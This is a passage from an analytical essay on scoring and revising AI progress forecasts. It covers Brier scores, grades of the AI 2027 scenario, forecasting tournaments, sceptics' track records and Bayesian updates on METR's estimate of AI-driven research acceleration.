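| Best FrontierMath score is at least 40% | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together pass $25 billion in annualised revenue | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
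| At least 2% of Americans call technology the country's top problem | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| **Average** | | | **0.20** | **0.86** | | **0.22** | **0.63** |

The bold forecaster wins on the Brier score but loses on the log score, and the loss is entirely due to the 98% forecast on SWE-bench. At 90%, the bold forecaster would have averaged 0.17 on the Brier score and 0.53 on the log score, and won on both. The log score suits decisions where overconfidence does serious harm, but one badly worded question can ruin a forecaster's average.

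Neither average shows whether you can take a forecaster's probabilities at face value. That depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster also needs the ability to separate likely from unlikely events, which statisticians call resolution. If half of all questions turn out "yes", someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Someone who answers 90% to half of the questions and 10% to the rest, with events happening at those rates, is just as well calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.09 instead of 0.25.

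Five questions are far too few to measure calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events an 80% chance each will see six or fewer happen about 12% of the time. AI questions are also rarely independent, since one new training method can raise test scores in mathematics, coding and computer use together. Forecasters' scores are comparable only on the same questions, because easy questions improve everyone's score. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with people on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores appeared to beat the crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts.

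### Why a single distant date can hardly be scored

Suppose one forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, including 10% by the end of 2026, while another gives it 5% and 1% for the same dates. The first forecaster therefore gives a 90% chance that 2026 will end without AGI, and the second gives 99%. If it does, a reader who began by trusting them equally should favour the second by only 52% to 48%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the reader should favour the second by about two-thirds to one-third. Even then, the reader has seen only one outcome, and the second forecaster may have been lucky.

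Some people use changes in expert opinion as an interim score. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, notes that experts' median forecasts for AGI moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years, towards the 2027 date he called "strikingly plausible". This shows that he anticipated other people's opinions, but it is weaker evidence about AGI because the experts could be wrong too.

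A question with one deadline can also hide a large error in timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, the forecast gets a fairly good Brier score of 0.16, even though it left a 40% chance that this would take at least 14 years longer. Asking for the probability at several dates would have revealed the error.

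*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

### How fast reality is moving through *AI 2027*

A scenario needs a different kind of score, because nobody expects every event in a long story to happen on time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, asked how fast the world was moving along the path they had described:

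pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it really took

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. *AI 2027* predicted company valuations of $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that level until October. This took about six months instead of two, or about one-third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. *AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%.

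Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall quantitative progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged within categories first because they consider compute less central to the pace of AI progress than capability, and this lowered the result to between 58% and 66%.

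If the pace stays constant, it can also be used to calculate a new date. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence takes place over 2027, months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from month 32 to month 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

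In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Some of the rise may be because the August grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. Omitting them makes sense for estimating where the world is now, but a record of accuracy should keep every missed prediction.

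### Authors who mark their own work

The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own predictions, which is the obvious objection to the scores. They chose the measures and, for some, also supplied the "actual" figure. The clearest example is their estimate of how much AI speeds up research at the labs. They first made it in April 2025, before METR's trial found that AI had slowed developers down, and later decided that this initial figure had been too high.

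Suppose a scenario predicts that uplift will rise from 1.2 to 1.5 over a year, and its authors later decide that uplift actually began at 1.0 and rose to 1.25. The gain was 0.25, or 83% of the predicted 0.3. But the scenario had uplift reaching 1.25 after only two of the twelve months, so the pace is graded at 17%. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the real scenario's authors gave this kind of explanation for its actual uplift score, which was also 17%. The AI Futures Project says the revision "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh. Self-grading hasn't clearly raised the scenario's grade here, but it makes the grade for the measure closest to self-improvement depend mostly on the authors' opinions.

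Their verdict that most qualitative predictions were on pace is harder to trust. They admit that the passage on how labs train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They had also predicted that 2025 would bring no unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They were unsure whether to count xAI's Grok chatbot calling itself MechaHitler, because users had partly prompted it.

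Outside checks give similar results. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found the scenario largely correct on lab revenue, power use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking, but much less accurate on AI's effects on society. Johannes Haus, a consultant who split the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses, had estimated progress at about 70% of its projections.

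None of these grades tests the scenario's central claim. Up to mid-2026, a forecaster could stay close to the scenario by extending existing trends in revenue, chips and coding ability. The scenario departs from those trends only when AI takes over the research. METR's finding at Anthropic was the first real evidence on that shift, and Lifland and colleagues used it in November to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

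The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) page grades the report's own ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 70% if they count in full. The page keeps the original wording and gives a reason for each verdict, so a sceptical reader can regrade the predictions.

### How far forecasters underestimated AI

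The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most careful study of forecasting accuracy. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
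| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the benchmark figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions. Superforecasters averaged 12% on the three benchmarks and experts averaged 30%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' error was much larger. But there are only four questions, and two are about mathematics, so those two results are not fully independent.

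Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they weren't underestimating technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and direct air capture to remove 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide as it did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat simply extending the current trend.

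Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in earlier contests. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a forecasting competition on benchmarks including MATH. Experts and superforecasters both predicted scores that were too low. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Metaculus forecasts were among the best calibrated. This fits a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon.

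The volunteers who made forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey did much better than the 2022 groups. Epoch AI scored the median forecasts of 421 of them, most of whom already expected rapid progress.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
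| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans calling technology the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI suspects that many people didn't extend the existing trend in Cybench scores, and that others thought labs would avoid publishing alarming scores. The survey question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion became void when OpenAI removed the category.

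In 2026 even optimistic forecasts were often too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own predictions alongside other people's. In 2025 he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had hedged between the faster trend since 2024 and the older, slower one. He also thought of gains in percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 4% looked trivial, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

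The biggest miss was in mathematics research. In the 2024 round of Grace's survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### Grading the people who predicted a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on its predecessor by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought the gains from scaling up initial training had plateaued. The Obsolete Newsletter, which reviewed both stories, concluded that initial training had diminishing returns but that AI in general might not, because OpenAI's o1 model did better when it spent longer on a problem.

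The narrow claim held up for a while. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and its benchmark scores were disappointing for its cost. The claim then went largely untested, since Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that no company had done a substantially larger training run by early 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which was probably a much larger model, then scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, so making models larger may still have improved them more than it had seemed.

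The broad claim was wrong. The newsletter predicted that AI would keep improving, "albeit at a slower pace" than over the previous 12 years, but Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The newsletter also predicted that the first AI systems that could do advanced scientific research would probably cost more than human researchers. In the TasteVal experiments, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, though those tasks cover only part of research.

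Gary Marcus has the longest record among the sceptics, and it is mixed. He wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. He gave no measure or date for either claim, so neither can be scored. His confident prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025 was right. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid AI progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

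| Sceptical prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' simpler S-curve: time horizons level off at about three hours | Refuted | Even the low estimate for Mythos Preview is more than twice that |
| ARC Prize: AI will need many more actions than people on ARC-AGI-3 | Refuted | GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many |
| Marcus: Schmidt's forecast for mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Refuted | AI solved hundreds of open problems |
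| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | Correct | None arrived |
| Reports of a wall in initial training | Partly correct | GPT-4.5 disappointed, but few larger runs followed |
| Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Too vague | No measure or date |
| *A Bear Case*: no known method leads to human-level AI | Too vague | No date |
| *METR Time Horizons*: doubling time returns to about seven months | Open | Due by the end of 2027 |
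| Lunt: people will broadly acknowledge a plateau in language models | Open, and vague | Due by the end of 2027 |

The sceptics who have been proved wrong are the ones who made precise claims, and they deserve credit for that precision. A ranking that counted only clear misses would reward vague forecasts.

### Predictions that came too early

Optimists have made more failed predictions. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made, and that experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'.

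In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, and there were none. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they arrived years later than he predicted and on a far smaller scale. Both men treated success at the core task as nearly the same as replacing the worker, and underestimated the rare cases, legal responsibility and other duties that make up the rest of the job.

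AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled predictions as misses. These are Hinton's prediction, Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and Sam Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce that year. Todd judges company leaders less harshly and suggests, as a rule of thumb, reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

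The two verdicts conflict less than they seem. The Ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, and counts a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Amodei's prediction was a clear miss for 2025, although Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. Scores also depend on wording. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave *AI 2027* credit for saying that general-purpose agents would appear in 2025 but struggle to get widespread use, while Altman's looser claim about the same year was scored as a miss.

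Forecasting models with many parts can also fail because of one bad input. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast human-level AI from trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. In a retrospective that a reader quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander judged that her figures for spending and chip prices were close. But she had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, the first rate compounds to less than a fourfold gain and the second to a 243-fold gain. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input.

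### From benchmarks to research and the economy

Skill at predicting benchmark scores doesn't appear to carry over to long-range questions about AI. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. People can also agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly about how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI.

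RE-Bench illustrates the problem for research automation. Forecasters were almost exactly right that AI would pass the human expert's score in 2025. But the test's tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, so that success is little evidence of how accurate their forecasts are for research with neither feature. A better test would be whether they predicted changes in uplift or in a lab's pace of improvement, and their record on those is poor. *AI 2027* scored lower on uplift than on its other main measures because it predicted too fast a rise. Three months after the August regrade, its forecasters called the acceleration at Anthropic very unexpected, as their predictions had by then become too slow.

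Forecasters made errors in both directions about the economy. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But most of them were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

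Politics has been harder still to forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would reason in written notes and then become agents, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. *AI 2027* shows a similar split. Its worst miss in the August grading was on how many people would name AI as a major public concern, and its authors see no sign that China has merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

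Nardo argues that extending trend lines gave some forecasters an edge when the main question was what AI could do, and that this edge shrinks as governments and markets gain influence over the outcome. This applies directly to forecasts for 2027, because most of them assume that nobody slows development down, which depends on politics.

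## Combining the evidence and revising the forecast

A forecaster who uses a trend line, a model of the feedback loop, lab data and a survey gets several dates that disagree. To combine them into one probability, the forecaster has to decide how much to trust each method and how far each new result should change the forecast. The AI Futures Project has published the reasoning behind its forecasts four times since December 2025, so readers can see why the forecasts changed and judge whether they changed by the right amount.

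### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs, and counts how many reach a milestone by each date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides each future into three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The December version projected when METR's time horizon would reach the length that the forecasters guessed would amount to an Automated Coder (AC). They then adjusted the date because the supply of chips and staff may grow more slowly, AI already speeds up some research, and each doubling of the horizon may take less time than the last.

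Next, AI matches the best human researcher in research taste and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This step is faster if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, and slower if there isn't enough compute to promptly run experiments with all the extra code.

After SAR, AI improves itself without human researchers. The simulated futures range from superintelligence within months to a slowdown that only more chips can overcome. The fastest futures usually require a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's research uplift quicker than the last. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, this happened in 38% of runs, and in the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

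The date for AC depends on an anchor, which is a measured trend that the forecasters extend to the milestone. Because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AC, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other anchors in August: revenue and coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version extends uplift minus 1:

months to AC = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

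Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would move AC up to November 2027.

The forecasters weight the three anchors and then adjust the result by judgement. In December, Lifland set his AC median at mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment to the model behind Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), and thought later evidence had supported that adjustment. Kokotajlo added a year to his own dates.

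### Four forecasts in a year

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in about 2030 | AC in mid-2032 | New model, with less help from AI before AC |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster than expected |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | New anchors and better data |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

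The December model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. In the five-year comparison, about two years of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up from early AI systems. Slower growth in chips and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and changes to other inputs each added about a year.

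In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed part of this in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four after METR revised its tasks and newer models stayed on the fast trend. He also cut his estimate of the 80%-success horizon needed for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

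Most of the shift in the forecast came from measurements of faster doubling. The lower target, which was a judgement about a single model, contributed less. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour, so reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings. With a constant doubling time, that is 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the target to one working year saves only another six months. The full model gives earlier dates because its doublings speed up.

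In August the medians moved less, and the authors called the change slight. They were encouraged that the three anchors gave similar dates for AC. They also added the time needed to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for AC were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070.

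METR then published its report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues called the biggest reason for their November forecast of SAR in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

### A result the model had given less than 4%

Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimates are right, AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate by November. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as its historical rate and attributed 80% of the increase to AI, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. In the team's reproduction of the trend in *AI 2027*, the same speed-up comes around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Progress was therefore about five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, though it had been behind on most others.

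Even in the most aggressive version of the August model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. The miss could have happened by chance, but it should still lower trust in the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% sure of the model and had given 20% to a faster alternative in which the same result had a 30% chance. Their trust in the model should then fall to 35%.

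December's correction may have gone too far. The largest part of it reduced the speed-up from AI that can't yet do all the coding, which METR's estimate suggests was too low. But the old model contained a bug, so going back to it wouldn't solve the problem.

METR's estimate could also be wrong. Suppose its method would always detect a real speed-up of 1.7, but would report one 10% of the time when the true figure was lower. Someone who fully trusted the August model should expect a correct finding 4% of the time and a false one 9.6%. If METR reports the speed-up, that person should think the report about 71% likely to be wrong. A surprising measurement is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement, and the forecaster has to judge how much to doubt each.

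Lifland and colleagues' main model-based estimate attributes the model's error entirely to its inputs. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date for SAR in those futures is February 2027. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. But this method assumes the 1.7 figure is correct and relies on the few runs that happened to be fast enough. If the model is wrong about something other than its inputs, those runs may match the November figure for the wrong reasons and become inaccurate soon afterwards.

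More data can also make the forecast later. When the team also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up had risen faster in most of the runs kept until then.

### The November methods and what they share

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler methods.

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | METR's estimate, with further automation | February 2027 |
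| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing research speed-up from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Growth after a software-only singularity begins | Some time in 2027 |

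Two of the methods each give two dates. The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. Uplift per ECI point gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if the whole speed-up from AI automation has come in the past year.

Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The labour-uplift date could be too early if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model assumes a software-only singularity, so it can't be evidence that one will happen. Anyone who gives one a 40% chance of happening should give the model's date at most 40% of the weight.

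The five or six methods that point to 2027 all rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The filtered model, the research-taste line and one version of uplift per ECI point all depend on the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The other version and the labour-uplift method use staff reports, and the automation levels also come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress is a temporary burst, or unlike progress elsewhere, all of these dates are probably too early. Cotra's extrapolation also starts from the METR report, so the two should not be counted as independent evidence.

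The formula for survey respondents who share the same mistakes also applies to forecasting methods. Five methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 give only as much information as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent methods. If each method is typically wrong by eight months, their average is typically wrong by about seven months, compared with less than four if their errors were independent.

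Allowing for a shared mistake can move a forecast from "likely" to "less likely than not", even if the estimate from each method stays the same. Suppose a forecaster takes the first five methods in the table to imply chances of 85%, 60%, 55%, 50% and 30% that SAR arrives by the end of 2027. The average is 56%. If there is also a 30% chance that the Anthropic data are misleading, and SAR has only a 10% chance in that case, the overall figure is 0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 10%, or 42%. Averaging probabilities works better here than averaging dates, because a method may leave some chance that SAR never arrives, and "never" can't be included in an average of dates.

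Evidence from other companies would add more than another extrapolation from Anthropic's numbers. So far, it is less dramatic than Anthropic's. Google reported in October that it had seen no significant end-to-end acceleration, and OpenAI's agents still needed human help on most of their longer research tasks.

### Is one report enough?

Because of the redactions, the 1.7 has far less public support than the 1.9-fold rise in the growth of scores, as 凤凰网 notes.

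The estimated speed-up of 1.7 falls quickly under other reasonable readings of the evidence. If the acceleration is 1.4, the figure METR gets when it includes other developers' models, the speed-up from AI is 1.3. If AI's direct share of the increase is also only 44%, as Tadepalli estimated after separating out experiment compute, the speed-up is about 1.2. The research-taste method is less sensitive, since the same progress would take 36% longer at 1.4 times the old pace than at 1.9 times. That moves its dates from July and September 2027 to about October 2027 and January 2028. The February date is therefore the one to discount most.

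### Revising too often, or too late

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December and then earlier in April, August and November, so a reader might fairly doubt that the latest forecast will last longer than the others. A forecaster who never revised would be ignoring the evidence, so the number of revisions matters less than whether anyone could have predicted their direction. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision already has reason to make it.

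Three moves in the same direction are a weak sign that the forecasters reacted too little each time. Even if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

Kokotajlo also has a good defence against the charge of following fashion, because he wrote down in December what would change his mind. He said that continued fast growth in time horizons would shorten his timelines, though he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. Horizons kept growing quickly. He also said that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would shorten his timelines, and that a doubling or less would lengthen them. The leading company's annualised revenue rose from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $65 billion by September, which is slightly faster than fourfold a year. He also asked for better data on coding uplift, and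 when some arrived he used it as an anchor for his forecast.

Mowshowitz thinks the November update was in the right direction but months late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress all year, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.5 or more. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, and notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

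The criticism is partly fair. A forecaster who gave less than 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 by November should have revised that forecast when Anthropic published its figure in September. But a company's statement about its own progress deserves less weight than a check by outsiders who have seen the internal data, so METR's report still justified a further update. METR's judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold by mid-July also drew on private data, so outside forecasters couldn't have made it in August.

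Mowshowitz still puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. When growth is exponential, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration causes a large error in the predicted date. He therefore considers a plan equally bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

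### Updating on three hypotheses

Bayes' rule makes each of these judgements explicit. For 2027, the three expectations in this field become:

- **Ceiling:** capability gains fall below a quarter of their 2026 pace, although labs keep spending and nobody deliberately slows down.
- **Steady progress:** AI improves quickly, perhaps even at Anthropic's new pace, but the pace doesn't keep rising.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration:** each gain in AI speeds up the next, and the pace keeps rising.

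The forecaster gives each hypothesis a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Ceiling | Steady progress | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before November | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| Chance of a report like METR's | 5% | 20% | 60% |
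| Chance of the weaker results from Google and OpenAI | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Product | 0.0025 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| **Probability afterwards** | **2%** | **58%** | **40%** |

This forecast gives METR's report a 20% chance of appearing if progress is steady, because a lab can speed up once without the gains compounding, and because METR could be mistaken. Unlike METR's report, the weaker results from Google and OpenAI count against a self-sustaining loop across the industry, since they are less likely if one has begun.

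Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds of self-sustaining acceleration over steady progress by 1.8. Someone who started with 5% for self-sustaining acceleration, 70% for steady progress and 25% for a ceiling should now give self-sustaining acceleration 11%. Someone who started with 50%, 45% and 5%, respectively, should now give it 66%. Two careful people can therefore revise their forecasts in the same direction after reading the same report and still disagree widely.

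A forecaster can discount METR's report by assuming a 50% chance that its redacted evidence is sound, and a 20% chance under any hypothesis that an unsound report would have reached the same conclusion. The probability that METR would report this conclusion is then 12.5% with a ceiling, 20% with steady progress and 40% with self-sustaining acceleration. The table below also shows what happens if a forecaster ignores the report, or counts it three times by treating two other people's extrapolations from it as new evidence. The last column assumes a 70% chance that SAR arrives by the end of 2027 under self-sustaining acceleration, 10% under steady progress and zero with a ceiling.

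| Weight on METR's report | Ceiling | Steady progress | Self-sustaining acceleration | SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 11% | 72% | 17% | 19% |
| Half trusted | 6% | 64% | 30% | 27% |
| Fully counted | 2% | 58% | 40% | 34% |
| Counted three times | Under 1% | 14% | 86% | 62% |

Counting the report three times changes the forecast more than trusting it instead of ignoring it. All four SAR figures are conditional on no substantial slowdown.

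### Deciding now how to update later

Forecasters can more easily be honest about what a result would mean before they see it. Suppose METR repeats its assessment in May 2027. A forecaster whose current probability fully accounts for the first report could write down today the chance of each possible finding and calculate the new probability that would follow from it.

| AI-driven speed-up found in May | Chance with a ceiling | Chance with steady progress | Chance with self-sustaining acceleration | New probability of self-sustaining acceleration |
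|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 68% | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 30% | 60% | 25% | 22% |
| Above 2.5 | 2% | 10% | 65% | 82% |

The three new probabilities, weighted by how likely each finding is, average 40%, the same as today's forecast. They should match, because a forecaster who expects the probability to rise or fall on average should change the forecast now. An unchanged speed-up of 1.7 would count heavily against self-sustaining acceleration. If the speed-up really rose from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months, and the same growth over another six months would bring the total speed-up to about 3.5.

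The final table applies the same idea to the rest of 2027. 凤凰网 reports from METR's chart that AECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 a year since. The row on Claude-led research draws on Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of the year. The other thresholds are judgements. All the predictions assume that labs keep adding compute and don't deliberately slow down.

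| Date in 2027 | What to check | Ceiling | Steady progress | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Has any lab reached SAR? | No | Almost certainly not | Even odds, if the filtered model is right |
| 31 May | AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic (about 1.7 in November 2026) | Below 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Above 2.5 |
| 30 June | Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads (26% in August 2026) | Below 35% | 35% to 50% | Above 50% |
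| 30 September | Pace of progress at OpenAI and Google | Falling | Fast, but not rising much | Rising at both, as it did at Anthropic |
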